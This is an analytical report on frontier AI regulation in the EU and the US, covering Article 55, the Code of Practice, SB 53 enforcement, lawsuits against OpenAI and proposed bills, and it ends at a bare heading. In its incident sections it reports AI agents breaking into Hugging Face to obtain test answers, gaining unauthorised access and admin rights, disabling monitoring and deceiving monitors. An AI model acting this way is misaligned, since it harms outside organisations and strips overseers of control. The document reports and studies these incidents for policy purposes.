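The final Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and puts its strictest duties on those with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that a model is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Article 55 gives their developers four duties:

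- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. Independent experts answered some of these questions in the Code of Practice, which they drafted with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. The EU published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

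A company that signs this chapter must write a framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework must explain how the company will assess and mitigate systemic risks, who there is responsible for them, and how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The company makes that decision using measurable risk tiers, which it defines mainly by what a model can do and which include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached yet. Anthropic and OpenAI had already adopted the same if-then structure.

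The company must then follow the framework. It has to examine four risks for every covered model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. If it finds a risk unacceptable under its own criteria, it has to either add safeguards and assess the model again or hold back the release.

Before putting the model on the EU market, the company sends the AI Office a report that describes the model and its safeguards and justifies the conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release, as it would under a licensing system, but the company has to give officials an argument they can test. The public may see much less, because the company has to publish summaries of its framework and reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

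### Signing the Code and refusing it

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, but Meta refused, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, signed only the safety chapter.

The main benefit of signing is predictability. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with Article 55, and the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. The Commission can also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. But signing doesn't prove compliance, and a signatory that ignores the Code can still break the Act.

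Meta refused to sign the Code, saying in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with Article 55 by showing the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which could include its own safety framework. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that it may face more requests for information and access. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for a company that rejects it, though Meta could try to persuade officials that a different precaution works just as well.

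### The argument about outside evaluators

The Act leaves open who should test a model. Its preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code went further in a March 2025 draft, which would have required companies to get an independent outside assessment before release unless the model was safe enough to do without one.

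Industry groups, including the trade association CCIA, complained that outside assessments would be burdensome. They had a reasonable legal point, since a code that helps companies comply with the Act shouldn't add a duty that lawmakers left out. The chairs could fairly answer that the Act requires adequate risk assessment, and that a company assessing itself may not provide it.

The chairs kept outside evaluation in the final Code but left exceptions. A signatory should normally have independent evaluators test each new model, with further outside evaluation of its most capable models at least every six months. The evaluators should get enough computing power and information, and the Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days with the model before release. They should also get a version with minimal safeguards where that is relevant and secure. These terms address many of the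 access problems that weaken outside testing elsewhere.

However, a company can skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already gone through the process. It can also proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early and couldn't find qualified ones. The first exception saves effort on minor updates, but the company itself makes the initial judgement of similarity. The second could matter a lot while qualified evaluators are so scarce.

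### When a weak framework breaks the law

The Act differs most from the American state laws in requiring companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks whatever their frameworks contain. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a company generally can't be penalised for skipping a biological-weapons test it never promised to run.

Suppose a developer releases a model in the EU without testing whether it can help make a biological weapon. If the developer had promised the test, the broken promise would be evidence against it. If it had deleted the promise the day before release, or never made one, the Commission could still argue that the developer hadn't properly assessed the risk. A signatory would have an especially weak defence, because biological weapons are among the four risks the Code requires it to examine. The framework could also be evidence of a breach if it showed that the developer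 had planned to do too little.

This standard is substantive but vague. The Commission could fairly easily show that a company had done no biological testing. It would have more trouble challenging a company that ran a few tests, set a high threshold and concluded that the risk was acceptable, because the Code lets companies propose their own criteria and experts could disagree about them. The first decisions by the Commission and the EU's courts will therefore determine much of what Article 55 means in practice.

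The penalties give companies more reason to take that uncertainty seriously. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The 3% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

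### The AI Office's new powers

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate a model, order a company to take corrective measures and impose fines, according to 高's (2026) overview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* set out how the European Commission will use these powers. The Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, and for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the examiners are doing. This is useful because a company that could watch the tests might learn how to pass them.

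The Commission can hire independent experts to do the evaluation. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. That could rule out some of the most experienced evaluators, who often work for the companies.

In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It can do this when there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and the evidence suggests at first sight that a company has broken the Act. Current frontier laws in American states contain no comparable power, but the Commission's power depends on it noticing the danger in time.

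### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In 2026, the EU also amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27. Its most significant change was to delay duties for many "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring and education, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models still began on August 2, the date set in the original Act.

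The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office's oversight of AI systems. The Act distinguishes these products, such as chatbots, from the models they are built on. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. When supervising these systems, it can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and make a company's commitments binding. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover to make a company cooperate.

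These additions should make it easier to investigate a company such as OpenAI, which sells products based on its own models. However, these powers cover only systems, and the Commission's authority over the models themselves comes from separate articles of the Act.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office already had a serious case to deal with. In July, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was in talks with both companies by July 31.

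On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. His firm represents AI developers in the EU, and he describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

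The Commission's public tone hardened in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the developers to get their house in order, and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quoting the news agency AFP). On October 9, it convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, to discuss the loss-of-control incidents.

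Five days later, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she didn't name the recipients. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

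As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have used these powers to fine a developer of a general-purpose model or restrict a model. It has had them for only four months, which is too short a time to conclude that it won't use them. Investigations need technical evidence, and the Commission has to give a company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine.

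Staffing may slow the AI Office down. Virkkunen told a member of Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). That is a respectable team for overseeing a handful of developers, but it would struggle to evaluate every major release in depth.

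Politics could matter more. Schwab and colleagues compared the rules in 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that only the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. They also discuss the view, held by Anton Leicht, a critic of this approach, that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The Trump administration has repeatedly criticised the EU's digital rules, and the most powerful developers are American. To take a leading American model off the market, the Commission would have to risk a dispute with Washington.

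The current investigation also faces a legal obstacle. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers therefore argue the Act doesn't cover what happens during testing. The Commission would have a better case if the agents ran on models the companies were already selling in the EU. If a model was unreleased, the Commission could still demand better safeguards once the company put it on the market, but it might have no power to punish the company for an earlier escape.

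## What companies did once their frameworks were enforceable

Since SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, California's Attorney General has been able to seek a fine from any large developer that breaks its own safety framework. The law has clearly changed which documents companies publish, but it is much harder to tell whether it has changed how they build and test models. There is less than a year of evidence and no good comparison group, because the law covered all the leading American developers at once. Those that sell in Europe have also had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, so an improvement in 2026 might be due as much to that act as to SB 53.

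### New documents for a new law

Most large American developers already had frameworks before California's duties began. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, so none of these eight needed SB 53 to write its first one.

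The companies without a framework would be a better test. Six that had promised one at Seoul hadn't published it when Stelling and colleagues finished their study: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. But most of these companies are outside the United States, and SB 53 only requires a framework from companies above both its computing and revenue thresholds, so the lack of a published framework doesn't show that any of them broke the law.

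SB 53 led to a second kind of document, written for regulators. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before the law's deadline. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead, because the older document was more comprehensive.

OpenAI published its equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, more than four months after the law took effect. Until then, its Preparedness Framework seems to have served as its legal framework, since the first public accusation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 was about that document. The new framework has risk tiers for four areas: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also covers handling and reporting critical safety incidents, getting input from outside experts, and changing the framework.

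Harmful manipulation and loss of control were not among the three main categories in the Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI had listed related dangers there, such as models that replicate themselves or undermine safeguards. The new document therefore broadened OpenAI's promises. But its four areas are the ones the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to examine, and its section on assessment uses the EU's term "systemic risk" throughout. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation, so OpenAI probably added it because of the EU's code. The section on critical safety incidents does use California's term.

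### What the frameworks promised

Stelling and colleagues give the best picture of companies' commitments before SB 53 applied. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in older high-risk industries, such as nuclear power and aviation, and sorted them into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total score. One criterion is whether a company has stated the most risk it will accept of each kind. A company could meet it by giving a number of deaths or just by describing a scenario.

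A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention it, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others reviewed the scores.

| Area | Median company | Best company | Best practice from all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
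| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows the score a company would get if it copied the best of the twelve on every criterion. A typical company could therefore triple its score just by copying the others. OpenAI came second overall with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

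The low totals partly reflect a hard test. Stelling and colleagues compared a young industry with ones that have had decades to develop their methods, and they describe their criteria as aspirational. The particular gaps are more informative than the totals:

- **Unknown risks:** no company scored above 10% for having a way to find kinds of danger that it hadn't already listed.
- **Acceptable risk:** every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words like "severe", with nothing to measure.
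- **Loss of control:** companies mostly described research they hoped to do rather than precautions they would take.
- **Pausing:** most companies used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and often didn't make clear who had the final say.
- **Internal checks:** seven of the twelve scored nothing for involving internal auditors.

These gaps matter more once frameworks have legal force, because the Attorney General can hardly enforce a promise to pause "as appropriate". Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards without any company breaking a promise.

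These scores only rate what companies wrote, though, which may differ from the precautions they take. A company could also score well for having a threshold even if it set that threshold too high to be useful. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Another project, AI Lab Watch, used a broader set of evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead.

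xAI shows how far a document and a company's conduct can diverge. It had promised to share evaluation results, but then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card. A draft of its framework had included specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. The final version, published the following month, left those thresholds out.

This all happened before SB 53 applied. The law would now penalise the company for breaking its promise, but not for removing the thresholds if it explained why.

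To find out whether SB 53 improved the frameworks, someone would need to score the current versions on the same 65 criteria. The existing scores cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not its replacement. Even a large improvement would be hard to attribute to SB 53, because many of the criteria resemble measures in the EU's Code.

### What companies changed in 2026

In February, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic made the year's best-known framework revision. It dropped its commitment to pause, partly because competitors hadn't matched it.

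SB 53 didn't prevent Anthropic from revising its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy wasn't the framework the law required Anthropic to have, so the law probably didn't cover the revision. Even if it had, Anthropic would only have had to publish the new version and its reasons, which it did anyway.

Some people hoped SB 53 would create a level playing field, and Anthropic had supported the bill partly to relieve this kind of competitive pressure. But about five months after Newsom signed it, Anthropic still gave that pressure as its reason for changing its policy. The revision doesn't show that Anthropic became less careful in practice, and Anthropic might have cut more from the policy without the law.

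OpenAI's changes went in both directions. It broadened its written commitments in May, and in August it announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. After the Hugging Face break-in, it also said it was moving its tests into more isolated environments, restricting their internet access and adding monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A safety law is supposed to produce changes in conduct like these, but they came after a very public failure, and OpenAI would have had good reason to make them without SB 53.

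ARI is harsher on the industry, arguing that each of the three leading developers had "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments" over the previous two years, with no external standard to stop them. More than a year of that period came before SB 53 applied, so this is better evidence about voluntary commitments than about the law. But it suggests that companies were already used to revising their promises when those promises became enforceable.

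### Two accusations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over several model releases. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI had rated the model as High for cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

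OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it released with the model, OpenAI had tried to clarify the wording by saying that a High rating alone didn't require the extra safeguards. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

The dispute shows a weakness in enforcing rules that a company writes for itself. OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence, then explained what it meant in the same document that announced the model's results. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but it's unclear whether they would treat a safety framework the same way. If they don't, a company could benefit from leaving its framework ambiguous.

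The second accusation, made in September, relies less on interpretation. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new framework commits it to assessing each new model in all four areas and assigning it a risk tier from one to three in each. After publishing the framework in May, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The safety reports for these releases didn't mention the tiers.

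Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said companies are free to choose their own rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it." OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that it used the newer document to explain how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. But when a large developer releases a model, SB 53 requires it to summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary if it assessed Astra for loss of control, and if it made no such assessment, it seems to have skipped a step it had promised.

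OpenAI's best defence may be that its other evaluations amounted to the same assessments under different names. That argument works fairly well for cybersecurity, where OpenAI publicly rated Astra as Critical, but less well for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk.

If OpenAI did break the law, the maximum fine would depend on how a court counts violations. It would be $3 million if the court counted one violation for each release, or $12 million if it counted one for each missing tier, since there were three releases and four areas. As of early December, the state doesn't appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 over either accusation.

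The September case shows that publication can help outsiders check a company. The Midas Project noticed the missing tiers without inside access, by comparing a public promise with public reports. But this method only catches omissions visible in published documents, and wouldn't reveal that a company had run a promised test carelessly.

OpenAI's most demanding precaution of the year was to pause some training and delay Astra under the Preparedness Framework. That same summer, it allegedly left out a much easier step under its legal framework. This is only one company, but its behavior doesn't fit well with the idea that the threat of a $1 million fine drove its decisions. OpenAI had bigger reasons to be careful with Astra, including what the model could do.

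### The break-ins and the reporting threshold

SB 53's incident rules were supposed to apply regardless of what a company had promised. AI agents first seriously tested those rules in the summer of 2026, and the rules mostly did not cover what happened.

According to California's complaint, as Xinhua reported, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days in July. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and it found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. It concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

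California said the break-in didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the law's categories require actual harm, and no public account of the break-in describes an injury or anything close to $1 billion in damage. Scott Wiener, the law's author, told Pho that the narrower approach had been a mistake. New York's original RAISE Act, which didn't require harm, would probably have covered the break-in.

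The law's clause on deception is harder to rule out. It requires no harm, only that a model got around its developer's controls by deception, outside a deliberate test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The table applies the definition to the main incidents that are public. The three after the Anthropic one come from the Attorney General's complaint and from his account of what OpenAI reported:

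| Incident | What happened | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI agents accessed five customer datasets | No, according to the state |
| Three outside organisations | An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access | Probably not |
| Foreign government databases | OpenAI agents targeted systems that hold health information | Probably not |
| OpenAI's own infrastructure | Agents obtained administrator-level access | Only if the agents deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes |
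| OpenAI's monitoring | Internal agents suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring | Possibly, under the same clause |

The last incident is the closest fit, because the agents were doing internal work rather than taking a test, and they got around OpenAI's monitoring. But an agent can switch off an alarm without lying to anyone, so a company could argue that no deception took place. It could also argue that the incident didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company makes both judgements first, because it has to decide whether to file a report.

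The state's position may also have changed. Boone reports that in the lawsuit, Bonta accuses OpenAI of developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If he can prove that this happened in a real incident and made a catastrophe materially more likely, OpenAI may have had a duty to report it after all.

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on July 21. The public doesn't know which incidents, if any, companies have reported to the Office of Emergency Services under SB 53, and the office's anonymised annual reports won't start until 2027.

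According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The incidents may vary a lot in seriousness, and SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of them.

This is a serious problem for a law whose supporters describe it as a way to give lawmakers evidence. The state learned the total by investigating after another company noticed an incident. But the figures can't show whether SB 53 made OpenAI more or less open, because nobody has a similar count from before the law.

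A lower threshold would not help with incidents that companies miss. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can comply more easily than one that watches closely.

Companies are also relying more on AI for monitoring. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag one or two of every thousand records of agent activity, or about 100,000 a week, and that people review about 50 of those. The paper also points out that the year's loss-of-control incidents involved every leading AI company and all began with models that companies were using internally. The public can't see whether any company anticipated these incidents, because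 the summaries of internal risk that companies send the state are confidential.

The break-in changed OpenAI's position on SB 53. On August 21, the company called for California to strengthen the law, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. The law didn't cover the break-in, but the incident seems to have influenced OpenAI's position more than eight months under the law had. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought stricter rules might also help OpenAI by putting obstacles in front of its competitors.

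### The law California actually used

When California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, he relied mainly on older laws. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53.

SB 53 could still support the state's case. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state can base a claim on a company's violation of another statute. But California could have brought the case described in the introduction without SB 53. The introduction accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missing signs that its agents had escaped, and misleading the public about its safeguards.

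The older laws also offer more useful remedies, since a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, while SB 53 provides only for fines.

The fines in this suit might be small. Xinhua reports that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court counted every user OpenAI misled.

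The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it had strong safeguards, an accusation very close to the idea behind SB 53. California could therefore give some legal weight to a company's promises before it had a frontier AI law, which makes SB 53's contribution look smaller. SB 53 still makes the state's job easier, because the Attorney General can act on a broken framework commitment without showing that anyone was misled.

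OpenAI disputes the state's account, saying it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the break-in and has worked constructively with the Attorney General's office. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet decided who is right, so the suit shows what California is willing to try but doesn't establish that OpenAI did anything wrong.

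Other officials are also using general powers. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was stepping up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. These investigations could make companies more careful in 2027, which would make it even harder to tell how much of the change came from SB 53.

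## Whether light laws lead to stronger ones

Many supporters of SB 53 hoped lawmakers would soon go further. The Carnegie Endowment called the law a "first step", and ARI called it a good first step, though it considers the law far too weak.

The hope is that light laws will lead to stronger ones. SB 53 makes companies publish their frameworks and report serious incidents, so lawmakers can see which risks nobody is managing well and write stricter rules. The second law should also be easier to write because the state already has definitions and an office that receives reports. If this prediction is right, stronger laws should reuse SB 53's text and respond to information it produced. The groups that opposed New York's RAISE Act predicted something similar, but they saw it as a reason to stop that act.

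ARI worried that the light law would become a ceiling. A company that can accept SB 53 has a good reason to ask Congress to copy it and stop states from going further. Something similar happened with cigarettes, when weak federal rules overrode stronger state efforts. If the critics are right, we would expect companies to promote SB 53 as a national model and federal bills to combine similar duties with preemption of state laws.

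### Stronger rules in Congress

By September 2026, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would go well beyond companies' own frameworks. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the bill would give AI developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the bill, the government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

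Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were also discussing whether the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps. With that power, the secretary could ask for evidence even from a company that had never promised a biological-weapons test, and the company would find it hard to explain why it had not run one.

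How strong this would be in practice depends on who runs the tests. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes that question as the main dispute. Senator Maria Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. If companies ran the tests themselves, officials would have to decide whether to block a model based on evidence from the company that wanted to release it.

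On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators disagreed about how far it should go. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said the committee couldn't take up the bill until after the November election.

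In the House, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, as SB 53 does, and add outside checks on companies' work. The government would also get an emergency power to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" because states could still adopt stronger protections.

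Other proposals are narrower. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that in October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

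### California's proposed limits on computing power

In his September order, Governor Newsom asked experts about audits and about placing evaluators inside companies. The order itself put no new safety duty on developers, but his administration's report led to bills that would. Mowshowitz says that AB 1, which would revise SB 53, and a second bill, SB 27, both carry out the report's recommendations and in some places go further.

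State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. SB 53 lets a company decide how to manage the risks of using its models internally, but SB 27 would let the state limit how fast the company moves.

Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) and Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describe the main requirements:

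- **Monthly reports:** companies would publish how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the figures.
- **A cap:** companies could devote only a limited share of their computing power to self-improvement.
- **A waiting period:** companies would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others.
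- **State control:** California's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. It could also require a minimum share of computing power for reducing risks.

The office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options before it imposed such limits. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but didn't name them.

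A cap on the share of computing power a company can use for self-improvement allows more of it whenever the company buys more chips. Suppose the cap is 20% and a company has 1 million chips, so it can use 200,000 for self-improvement. If it buys another million to serve customers, it can then use 400,000, even though it hasn't become any safer. A fixed limit would avoid this problem, but the state would have to keep revising it as chips improved.

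The state would also have to define self-improvement. An engineer who trains a model to write better code could be improving a product, speeding up AI research, or both. *DEMOCRATIC GOVERNANCE OF FRONTIER AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. Independent evaluators could check a company's calculations, but they would still need a rule for deciding which work counts as self-improvement.

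Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 despite expecting some "very good objections" to its key provisions. A year earlier, Mowshowitz would not have endorsed a bill like this, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. Mowshowitz now thinks that AI self-improvement may be less than a year away and that the risk is worth taking.

The new session has stricter bills than SB 27. According to Mowshowitz, SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes it as a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) counts more than a dozen AI bills, including one that would make developers criminally liable if their models escaped human control.

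### What prompted the new bills

Stronger proposals followed SB 53, but information disclosed under SB 53 doesn't seem to have been the main reason for them. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to give legislators its first annual report on incidents until 2027, and legislators introduced AB 1 and SB 27 before then. Companies' summaries of their internal risks are confidential. Legislators could read the published frameworks and transparency reports, but the sponsors' public statements are mostly about other things.

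Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems." Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. They had probably started writing the bill earlier, so the break-in may have affected how it was received more than what it contained. Lieu also cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the Commerce Department had restricted.

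Some of the pressure for further AI legislation did not depend on SB 53. Rozen attributes the pressure on Congress to the incidents and to public warnings from researchers who had left leading AI companies. In California, White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, Becker said that conversations with AI companies had shown how "terrified" they were of the risks. Leathley (2026) reports in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that legislators had also questioned company executives directly at an October hearing.

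SB 53 did make the new bills easier to write. AB 1 amends its text, and SB 27 would give new powers to the office that already receives SB 53's reports. Legislators also had a specific weakness to fix after California said that the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. White reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants the state to build on its existing AI safety laws as enforcement reveals more risks.

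The best evidence for the first-step prediction comes from Illinois. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, about two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The law adds annual audits to California's approach, so at least one state went further without being prompted by the break-in, that summer's most public failure. But Illinois legislators had seen a year of progress in AI and might have wanted audits even if California had not passed SB 53.

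California's history also makes it harder to credit SB 53, a light law, with leading to stronger ones. In 2024, before any state had a light frontier law, the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned unreasonably risky releases, but the governor vetoed it. Many legislators were therefore already willing to vote for stronger rules. SB 53 may have helped them return to those rules, but it can't have created their initial support.

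### How a federal law could become a ceiling

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. Suppose Congress copied SB 53 word for word but said nothing about state laws. A developer could publish the framework that Congress required and also run a test for biological-weapons risks that New York required. Since the developer could obey both laws, New York's would probably stay in force.

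Suppose Congress added a clause barring states from regulating how developers manage catastrophic risks. New York's test would probably be invalid, even though the federal law required the company only to describe its own approach. A company that had never promised to run the test could then skip it in all 50 states. A federal copy of SB 53 could therefore leave stronger state laws in place or override them, depending on whether it included such a clause.

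Dean Ball's draft federal transparency statute shows how such a clause might divide authority between the states and the federal government. It would leave states to regulate how people use and deploy AI, and would preserve general laws such as consumer protection and criminal law, but developers' own duties would come under a uniform national framework.

Much of California's AI legislation could survive this. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, describe SB 947, a bill that would regulate a use of AI by stopping employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire workers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI would also have a good chance because it relies on general laws, although OpenAI could object if a court told it how to test its models. Illinois's audits, AB 1's evaluators and SB 27's computing limits would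 be much less likely to survive because they all regulate developers.

### Attempts at preemption

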